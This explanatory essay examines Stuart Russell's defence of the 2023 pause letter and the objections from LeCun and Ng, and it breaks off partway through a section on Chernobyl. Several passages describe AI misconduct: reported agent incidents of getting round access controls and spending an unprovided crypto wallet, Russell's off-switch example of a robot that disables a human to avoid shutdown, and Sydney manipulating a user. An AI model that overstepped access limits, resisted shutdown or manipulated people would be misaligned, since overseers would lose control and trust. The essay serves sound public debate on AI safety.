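# Stuart Russell's defence of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

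## What the letter asked for and how Russell described it

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. His research deals with what he calls the control problem, which he described in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) as the question of how people can permanently keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. In March 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He then spent much of the year explaining and defending the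 letter.

The letter appeared in the same month as GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. On the US radio programme Science Friday, Russell explained how a company makes one (*An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*, 2023). The company starts with a blank network of about a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters. It then makes something like a billion trillion small changes to them, until the network predicts well across a training text of perhaps 20 trillion words, which Russell compared to all the books ever written. Next, people hold conversations with the model and mark its answers as good or bad, which Russell likened to saying "good dog" and "bad dog". Those marks lead to further changes in the parameters. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 misbehaved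 29% less often than its predecessor. Russell thought this was far from sufficient for a system whose inner workings nobody understood.

All of that computation is training. Release, or deployment, comes later, when the company makes the finished model available to users.

### The text

FLI's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but it became public a week later, on 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). A copy dated 5 May lists 27,565 signatures, and FLI's page showed 31,810 by August 2026. Russell is listed second among the lead signatories, after Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and before Elon Musk.

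The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opens *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) by arguing that AI systems that compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks, and that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The works it cites for the first claim include Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). FLI then argues that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence must be. It also quotes OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Russell uses for machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. OpenAI had written that independent review might at some point be important "before starting to train future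 systems", and FLI replied, "That point is now."

The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, though FLI named no inspector or method of verification. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

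During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write and adopt a shared set of safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts were to audit compliance. FLI said that a system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, it cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as a legal precedent. The phrase it quoted from them, that systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk", is a much weaker standard.

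FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on seven measures, as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and records of origin, to separate synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- a system of audits and certificates
- legal liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research
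- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The letter places this work "in parallel" with the pause. Akhil (2023), in FLI's monthly *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, was stricter, writing that the measures should be in place before laboratories train even larger models. The pause would then end only when governments had acted, instead of having a fixed minimum length.

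Two days after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) clarified its scope in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It said the pause would not stop all AI research or affect systems already on the market. It also conceded that the letter left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined, and suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, with the pause applying to runs above some threshold. This is practical because a laboratory can work out how much computation a run will use before starting it, but can learn what a model can do only after training it.

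### Russell's part in it

According to FLI, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Two months later Russell told CNN (2023), "I wasn't involved in writing the open letter". Both statements can be true if FLI showed him a draft or asked for his views and he wrote none of the text, but neither he nor FLI said what he advised.

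Russell sounded more closely involved with the letter on some occasions than on others. On Science Friday he spoke of the petition "that we are making", while to CNN he gave only what he thought was its underlying concern. His explanations therefore deserve more weight than those of a signatory who first saw the finished text, but the letter's wording takes precedence over them.

His public statements in 2023 included these:

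- 2 April: *The Guardian* published an article by Russell. According to his own centre's notice, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), he explained why hundreds of AI researchers had signed and argued that governments must step in if large technology firms refuse to see the risks.
- 5 April: he gave a public lecture, Russell (2023), in *How Not To Destroy The World With AI*, on what AI is and how it could benefit civilisation.
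- 7 April: on Science Friday he presented the moratorium as a request for precautions before deployment.
- 11 April: the Indian magazine Business Today published a first report of its conversation with him, Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter*. He said he was not asking for the AI revolution to stop.
- Spring: he gave an interview to the World Economic Forum at a conference in San Francisco, some weeks after the letter. The Forum issued it as a podcast in August.
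- 31 May: CNN published its interview.
- 25 July: he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on rules for AI.
- 12 September: he spoke at the CogX Festival in London. Fortune (2023) reported his case for permanent "red lines" that no AI system may cross.

CITRIS's *Can AI can be regulated?* records that he also discussed AI regulation on the radio programme On Point. By the summer he was discussing permanent laws rather than a temporary pause.

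### Three wordings of the pause

FLI's letter asks only for a halt to training, but Russell sometimes described the pause differently. He told the World Economic Forum that technology was moving fast while governments were slow, and he asked for a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" to let regulation catch up. In *'We do not understand how these systems work'*, Business Today's edited excerpts from its interview with him, he called for "a halt on the deployment" of LLMs more powerful than those already released. He also said that the petition asked developers not to release systems even more capable of causing problems.

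Four cases show how far apart these are.

| Case | Pause on training (the letter) | Pause on development and release | Pause on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People go on using GPT-4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researchers work on models less powerful than GPT-4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A laboratory trains a successor and keeps it private | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| A laboratory releases a successor it has already trained | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |

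The letter and Russell's accounts of it agree that the pause would not cover existing systems or work on smaller models. Russell told Business Today that existing systems could already cause problems, but he did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. The signatories also wanted more research on making current systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

The letter and the Business Today wording have opposite results in the other two cases. A halt on deployment would let a laboratory train and study ever larger models and use them internally, as long as it didn't release them to the public. The letter would forbid that training, but would let a laboratory sell a successor during the pause if it had finished training it beforehand. FLI is very unlikely to have wanted that, since it complained of a race to "develop and deploy" such systems, but the sentence that makes the request covers only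 training.

In the second phase of training, people rate a model's answers, and the ratings are used to change its parameters. On an ordinary reading of the letter, a laboratory whose successor to GPT-4 had completed only the first phase would therefore have to stop before teaching it to behave. FLI's suggested computing threshold might exempt that work, depending on where it was set and whether it applied to each training run separately.

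The version Russell gave the World Economic Forum is the broadest, because it covers both development and release. His other remarks in the interview count against reading "development and release" as a single process, which would exclude development without release. When the interviewer pointed out that no pause had followed, Russell replied that this was open to debate and cited three developments: new Chinese rules might in practice force LLMs off the market; Charles Schumer, the leader of the US Senate, had announced that he would introduce very strict regulation of AI; and OpenAI had said it would not be training GPT-5. He counted a halt in training, a halt in availability and the promise of new law as steps towards what he wanted.

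The looser wording also affected how he reported OpenAI's position. Russell told Science Friday that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had said governments might one day need to hold back further releases until systems met certain safety conditions, and he presented the petition as a suggestion that the day had come. But the OpenAI sentence that FLI quoted is about review before training. Russell knew the difference, because he gave CNN the letter's own wording, a pause on training. He probably used deployment as shorthand because he was describing to a general audience harms that occur only when a system is in use, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide.

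### Whether critics misread it as a ban on research

Russell told the World Economic Forum that there was "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter" and that some people thought it called for a ban on AI research. He was right that it did not call for an outright ban. FLI wrote in the letter that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the signatories asked for research to continue in a different direction.

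Two of the letter's most prominent critics came close to the charge. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held an online conversation against the pause on 7 April 2023, according to Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023). In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal "a delay in research and development" and likened it to obscurantism. He said he had no objection to regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research. A week later, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng headed his newsletter with a reference to "the recent proposal to pause AI research". Taken alone, the heading is wrong. But in the body Ng wrote of a pause in "cutting-edge" research and correctly described it as a suspension of work on models more powerful than GPT-4, so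 he had not misunderstood the scope.

LeCun's complaint is harder to dismiss as a misreading. A laboratory that trains a more powerful model and keeps it private is doing research and development in any normal sense, and the letter would stop it. The letter would therefore interrupt some AI research, though it would not ban it. Only the deployment wording leaves research unaffected, and under that wording Russell and LeCun disagree much less, since both accept public control over what companies release to users. They would still differ over timing, because Russell wanted proof of safety before release, while LeCun preferred to try products on a small scale and correct any real harm.

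Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was "product development", not AI research and development, and allowed that stopping product development was at least "a question". If so, a halt to training GPT-4's successors would mainly affect products, and his charge of obscurantism would be much weaker.

Using the deployment wording throughout would not have settled the dispute, because it does not cover everything Russell believed. In the World Economic Forum interview, he said that a company should not be allowed to release a system of the existing kind if it cannot make the system follow the rules. He said companies should not even develop AGI unless they already know how to keep control of it, and he compared doing so without that knowledge to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions.

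## Whether the danger justified a pause

Russell argued that developers do not understand how their models work inside, that training a model to imitate people may give it human-like goals, and that models are becoming more capable. He also argued that a system more capable than people must stay under human control, and that nobody knows how to keep it there. For this reason, he demanded that companies work out how to control AGI before they build it. He set out this argument most fully in his written testimony to the US Senate.

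### Opaque models and acquired goals

Russell called LLMs black boxes because people with access to a model can read every parameter and still not understand what the model does. When CNN asked whether companies should have to be open about how they adjust their models, he replied that it would make no difference, because the companies do not understand the result either. Impressive results can therefore be misleading, as his research group had found with Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. An average human player could beat them by playing in an unusual but legal style.

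Russell's claim about goals is more speculative. People write to win arguments, sell things or get elected. He reasoned that a network trained to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals, much as a network trained on a mixture of languages learns each language separately. Something in a conversation could then activate one of these goals, and the network would choose words to further it.

His example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him advice, then returned to the subject of his marriage. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

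Russell thought an acquired goal was the natural explanation for Sydney's behaviour, but conceded to the World Economic Forum that there could be others. He also recalled that Roose had invited the chatbot to indulge its dark side. A program that only continues a text plausibly might behave just as Sydney did once the conversation had become that kind of story. The case also doesn't show a goal that lasts beyond a single conversation. Russell expected that the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A system that worked against people over months would need much more consistent aims.

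Russell also described a danger that does not depend on imitation. In what he calls the King Midas problem, a machine pursues exactly the objective that people gave it, but the objective is wrong. His example was social media. Companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks, and he believes the algorithms learned to manipulate users into becoming more predictable. A more intelligent system could go further and block human interference, acquire resources or deceive people to achieve its objective.

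As evidence that AI's abilities were rising, Russell cited the investor Ian Hogarth's figure that the computing budgets of the largest projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from 30–50 years to 5–20 years. Russell's own approach to control is to build systems that start out uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. He told CNN that, by some estimates, fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this.

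### The limits Russell set on his own case

Russell told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue in a way that would be hard to manage, because LLMs seemed to be bad at long-term planning. He thought misuse was much more feasible. He said a propagandist could have a model read what someone had posted online and write an article to make that person less supportive of Ukraine. The propagandist could do this for a million people before lunch and, if it worked on one in ten, for 50 million in the afternoon.

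He also doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce AGI. In his testimony he listed three missing pieces: a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning and making discoveries, and the ability to plan over long periods. He said LLMs still could not reliably add numbers with many digits, despite having seen millions of examples.

These concessions make the case for a pause on training less direct. If LLMs will not become AGI just by getting larger, training a larger one is not in itself the dangerous step. Russell answered that LLMs are probably one component of AGI, that many groups were trying to add the others, and that nobody could predict when they would succeed. He told the senators that nobody could yet say which systems were the precursors of a catastrophic one. Any stopping point from GPT-4 onward was therefore arbitrary.

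Russell told the senators a story to show how badly experts can misjudge timing. On 11 September 1933, someone asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom within 25 or 30 years. Rutherford dismissed the idea as "moonshine". The next morning the physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's answer in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the neutron chain reaction.

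The story shows that a confident denial from the best expert in a field is not proof, and that a missing idea can arrive without warning, but it does not show that AGI is near. Experts have also dismissed many things that never came about, and those cases are seldom retold. Physicists and governments also had some years between Szilard's idea and the danger, since the first reactor ran in 1942 and the first weapon exploded in 1945. Russell drew the modest moral that it is better to prepare early and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. That supports starting safety work at once, but a further argument is needed to show that laboratories should stop training while others do that work.

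### LeCun and the design of objectives

In his conversation with Ng, LeCun said it was very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives. He and Russell had already argued about this in 2019, in a public online thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gain power, because both help it reach the goal.

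LeCun began the thread by sharing an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in which they argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In this model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

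Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and the chance of the person switching it off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, assuming pressing carries no penalty. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has given the robot any fear of death or wish for power.

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that they would also include a way to add new ones later. In the toy model, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for disabling the person. Disabling the person and then pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. LeCun's remedy works if the designers have thought of the harm. Zador unintentionally gave an example they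 might miss when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. The penalty would not apply because nobody would be injured, but Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

Russell and LeCun then argued about whether competent people choose bad objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a very powerful system had been running with the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company correctly changing an objective after seeing its bad side effects. Each was partly right, since Facebook had chosen a bad objective but was able to change it, and the system did nothing to prevent the change.

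They disagreed about whether people would always get a second attempt. LeCun thought it unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the thread, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human existence. He later added that as systems grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

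LLMs weaken LeCun's position in one respect, because nobody writes down their objectives in the way he had described. Developers choose what to reward in training, but the model may learn objectives other than the ones they intended. Russell told the Senate that this made LLMs worse than the King Midas case, and his remark also answers LeCun's objection. LeCun had partly anticipated the point in his conversation with Ng, where he agreed that making AI systems controllable was a real problem. He predicted that future systems would not follow the same design as GPT-4, so his confidence depended on the industry changing course.

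In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He said AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and compared worrying about its safety to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Russell had answered the off-switch argument four years earlier in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. He treated the argument as common among AI researchers, without attributing it to LeCun, and replied that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the move and prevented it. He did name LeCun when answering another claim, that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell's reply about the off switch applies only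 to machines that are already superintelligent. Developers can still switch off weaker ones, and have a chance to find their mistakes.

Russell also answered LeCun by name in an interview with the World Economic Forum, after LeCun accused him and others of being "prophets of doom". He said they were not predicting doom but saying that "we need to work on containment", and that AI would be safe and beneficial if people did that work properly. This is a fair correction, because his warning was conditional. But he doubted that existing safety work was enough, and told the Senate that further development towards AGI with the existing level of safety was likely to lead to unacceptable risk.

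### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng objected that the danger is remote. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes his best-known version of this objection, from 2015. Ng accepted that there might be killer robots in the far future, but said he did not work on preventing them for the same reason that "I don't worry about the problem of overpopulation on the planet Mars".

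Russell answered Ng by name in the 2019 article, arguing that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

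The asteroid comparison is a good answer to the claim that a distant problem can wait, but it makes the arrival of AGI seem more certain than it is. Nobody can calculate that arrival the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.

By April 2023 Ng had added reasons that the 2019 reply does not cover. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* he wrote that fears about speculative risks distract people from real ones and lead them to overestimate what AI can do. In the conversation with LeCun he compared AI with genetic research. He approved of the precautions biologists adopted in 1975, because a pathogen could escape and no government could call it back. He argued that AI would have to outsmart billions of people to escape, which he considered implausible for decades and perhaps centuries, and that governments could meanwhile order companies to shut down their servers.

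### Present harms

Some critics thought that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from people AI was already harming. They included Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots", FLI had cited. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. In a response quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

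*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, traced the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

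Russell discussed the phrase "stochastic parrot" with CNN as a description of LLMs, not in reply to the statement. He thought an LLM was more than a parrot, but could not say where it stood between a human being and a piece of paper with intelligent words on it. His other remarks do answer the charge of neglecting present harms, at least as it applies to him. When CNN turned to risks, he asked to start with the present, and talked about social media algorithms, biased filtering of job applications and automated blackmail. His Senate testimony likewise covers bias, manipulation, disinformation and lost jobs before AGI.

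Russell is more exposed to the charge of hype. He told the World Economic Forum that the release of these systems had added "hundreds of millions or billions of human-sized intellects to the world". He qualified this by saying that their minds were nothing like ours in shape, but it is still the kind of language to which the four authors objected. His Senate testimony counts against the charge, because he warned there that ChatGPT might not be answering questions in the usual sense. He also differed from the four authors over the causes of harm. They held people and companies responsible, while Russell thought that a system's own goals might become a further source of it.

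### What has happened since 2023

Later models made the technical doubts of 2023 out of date. Russell had argued that an LLM could not deliberate for long because each input passes through a fixed number of layers before producing an output. LeCun had told Ng that such systems "can't really plan at all". Developers got round the fixed number of layers by training models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and use each step as input for the next. Models now add long numbers correctly and carry out tasks with many stages. This progress removes one of Russell's reasons for not worrying about GPT-4. It also supports his advice not to bet against human ingenuity, although researchers extended LLMs further than he had expected.

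LeCun has not changed his mind about LLMs. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that they were not the future of AI and that machines with human-like intelligence would need a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A month later, according to Fortune (2026), he called doom narratives wrong and "extremely destructive", but he was referring to predictions of mass unemployment, not of machines taking over. The companies kept developing LLMs, so the change of design he had relied on in 2023 has not removed the problem of controlling them.

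The best evidence for Russell comes from OpenAI's own reports of misconduct by its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure scheme in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

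In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although the question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its chain of thought. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In its written reasoning, it described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

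These cases resemble the coffee robot more than they resemble Sydney. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating, because the automated scoring program gave a reward whenever it failed to detect the cheat. If he is right, the problem came from developers rewarding the wrong thing, which LeCun thought competent people would avoid, and not from agents absorbing bad goals from human writing. OpenAI's safeguards included an automated grader, but it did not consistently mark the hospital data agent's conduct as a problem.

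LeCun could reply that the damage was limited and that OpenAI then corrected its methods, much as he had said engineers would. The company cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. But OpenAI took months to notice some of the cases, and correction after the event works only if somebody notices the problem in time. The incidents also weaken the idea that only products need rules, because models caused harm outside the company while OpenAI was still training or testing them, which a halt on deployment alone would not have prevented.

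Russell's claim about opacity has held up fairly well. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and now concentrated on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

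Researchers do now know something about why models behave as they do. Lindsey's team uses its methods to investigate why Claude misbehaved in particular cases, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. But Lindsey also reported growing concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI could tell that its agents had considered the ethics of their actions by reading their chain of thought, which will become less informative if this trend continues.

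The critics' best evidence is that the catastrophe has not happened. Since the letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, companies have trained and released many such models, and vast numbers of people have used them for years, without any laboratory irreversibly losing control of one. In 2019 Russell mocked the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. He was right to reject it in that form, but this record gives some support to a more careful version. It is strong evidence that the next few models after GPT-4 were not about to cause a disaster, though Russell had not claimed they were. It is much weaker evidence about machines that exceed people in every relevant dimension, which were the machines he wanted the extra time to prepare for.

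## Whether a pause could work and what it would cost

A pause would help only if laboratories actually stopped training and governments used the time to write rules. Russell thought governments could write them. He told the World Economic Forum that some critics had called the letter a waste of time because "it's impossible to regulate anything", and replied that this was "simply not true". Other critics thought governments could impose a pause but that it would do harm or end too soon to matter.

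### Aeroplanes, cars and computing power

Russell gave aeroplanes and cars as everyday examples of successful regulation. He said people board aeroplanes because they trust them, and that this trust exists because governments regulate aircraft design and pilot training. Driving similarly depends on traffic lights and on rules for brakes, seatbelts and airbags. He added that these technologies would not exist without regulation.

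The examples refute the claim that nobody can regulate anything, but they are poor precedents for a pause because manufacturers kept building planes and cars before the rules arrived. The US government began to regulate aviation in 1926, more than two decades after the first powered flight, and set national safety standards for cars only in the 1960s. LeCun used the same history against the letter in his conversation with Ng. Early cars had bad brakes and no seatbelts, engineers and governments fixed these faults over time, and he expected AI to develop in the same way. Russell treated AI differently because "once you lose control, you don't get it back", but if he is wrong about that danger, the history of aviation and cars supports LeCun's position.

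Stopping an industry at short notice is also harder than setting standards for it. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) collected objections to the letter the day after it became public. Tim Hwang, head of the data company FiscalNote, shared some of the signatories' concerns but thought it "somewhat impractical" to "tell an entire industry to stop making money". Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science adviser, said of calls to pull the plug that she was "not sure there is a single plug".

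The Future of Life Institute replied that very few companies could train models larger than GPT-4. Such training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a September 2023 debate among people who thought AI was dangerous. They broadly agreed that a successful pause would require governments to monitor high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part. One participant, Nora Belrose, expected laboratories to evade the rules by renting hardware abroad, or by building models that stayed under the limit but used their parameters more efficiently. No government had such a monitoring system in March 2023, so an immediate pause would have depended on companies agreeing to it.

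### Asilomar

Russell's best example of scientists stopping voluntarily comes from genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and she gave up the experiment.

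In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers to halt two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria types of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume the work they had stopped about six months earlier, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

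This looks very like the pause FLI wanted, a halt of about six months, limited to the riskiest work and followed by common rules. But Russell credited the biologists with more than Asilomar delivered when he said that their restrictions eventually included a total ban on inheritable changes to the human genome and on human cloning. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, records that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion, so those bans must have come from elsewhere.

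Russell also cited a 2008 essay by Berg. In Russell's paraphrase, its lesson was that it is too late to regulate an emerging technology once commercial interests begin to dominate the conversation. Russell said the essay appeared in *Science*, but it was in *Nature*, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* correctly states.

Commerce was already affecting genetics during the halt. As Yi recounts, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974 on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded work, and university researchers under competitive pressure did not always follow them. In 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that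 the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his colleagues kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. Genentech lawfully avoided the restrictions by making an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover.

*Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI in genomics, says that scientists abandoned most of the Asilomar restrictions within a decade as competition grew. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, points out that many of the feared hazards turned out to be exaggerated. Competition was therefore probably not the only cause, and relaxing a rule because the danger has proved small is not a failure.

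Even so, a voluntary halt among biologists is weak evidence that competing companies would stop. The biologists mostly worked in universities and relied on public money, so the NIH could attach conditions to their grants. They also had a selfish reason to hold back. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". AI companies may share that fear, but most of their money comes from investors and customers, who would not want them to stop.

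If Berg's lesson is right, it also counts against a voluntary pause in 2023. Russell said that ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users and complained that technology companies were using their economic power to prevent regulation. By his own account, the easiest time to copy Asilomar had passed, and only governments could make unwilling companies pause.

### Government enforcement and the cost to research

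Ng objected to the pause for that reason. In tweets that Meyer quotes, he called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only government intervention could enforce it. He wrote that for governments to pause emerging technologies they do not understand "is anti-competitive, sets a terrible precedent, and is awful innovation policy". VentureBeat reported that, at his online event with LeCun, he said a pause imposed by government would "cause significant harm".

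Russell agreed with Ng that voluntary restraint was not enough. Discussing chatbots that give medical advice, he told the World Economic Forum that a voluntary code would be useless because "there's money to be made" in breaking it. He wanted fines as well as lawsuits, and compared the fines to those for speeding, which police impose without waiting for a driver to kill somebody.

Russell also answered the charge that governments do not understand AI. If developers complain that they cannot stop a system from misbehaving, he said, they should not release it. A nuclear power plant operator could not excuse an explosion by saying that explosions are difficult to prevent. Under this approach a regulator does not have to know how a model works, because it sets the required result and leaves the developer to achieve it. But the argument is much better suited to release than to training, because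 to halt training a government has to choose a size of model above which work must stop, and any size it chose in 2023 would have been arbitrary.

LeCun thought that slowing research would reduce the understanding engineers need to make AI safer, and Ng wanted more safety research instead of a "blanket pause". Researchers would still have had plenty to study during a pause, since GPT-4 had come out only two weeks before the letter and nobody understood the model well. But some problems appear only in more capable systems. OpenAI's reports of agents breaking through access controls, for example, concern models that could carry out long tasks, which GPT-4 did badly. A long pause would have delayed both these problems and their discovery.

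The pause would also have delayed useful products. Ng mentioned education and health care, and argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help many people. Users would have lost little during the six months themselves, because no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time. They would have felt the delay later, while waiting for GPT-4's successors.

Russell conceded much of this objection by emphasising release, because a rule on release would leave research alone. Such a rule would also have been closer to what OpenAI already did. Altman said the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before making it publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). But Russell also demanded that companies solve the control problem before building AGI, which would still require some limit on research.

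### Chernobyl and innovation

Russell argued that disasters kill innovation more effectively than regulation does. He told the World Economic Forum that after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year "dropped precipitously by a factor of about ten" and the industry almost ceased to exist. He said technology companies had "browbeaten and brainwashed" governments for decades into believing that regulation kills innovation.

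The fall was closer to fivefold, and Chernobyl explains only part of it. More than 30 reactors worldwide began supplying electricity in each of 1984 and 1985, compared with about half a dozen a year in the early 1990s. But reactors take many years to build, so the number that opened in the early 1990s mostly reflects decisions made before the accident. Construction starts had peaked at about 40 a year in the mid-1970s and had fallen by half or more by the early 1980s.

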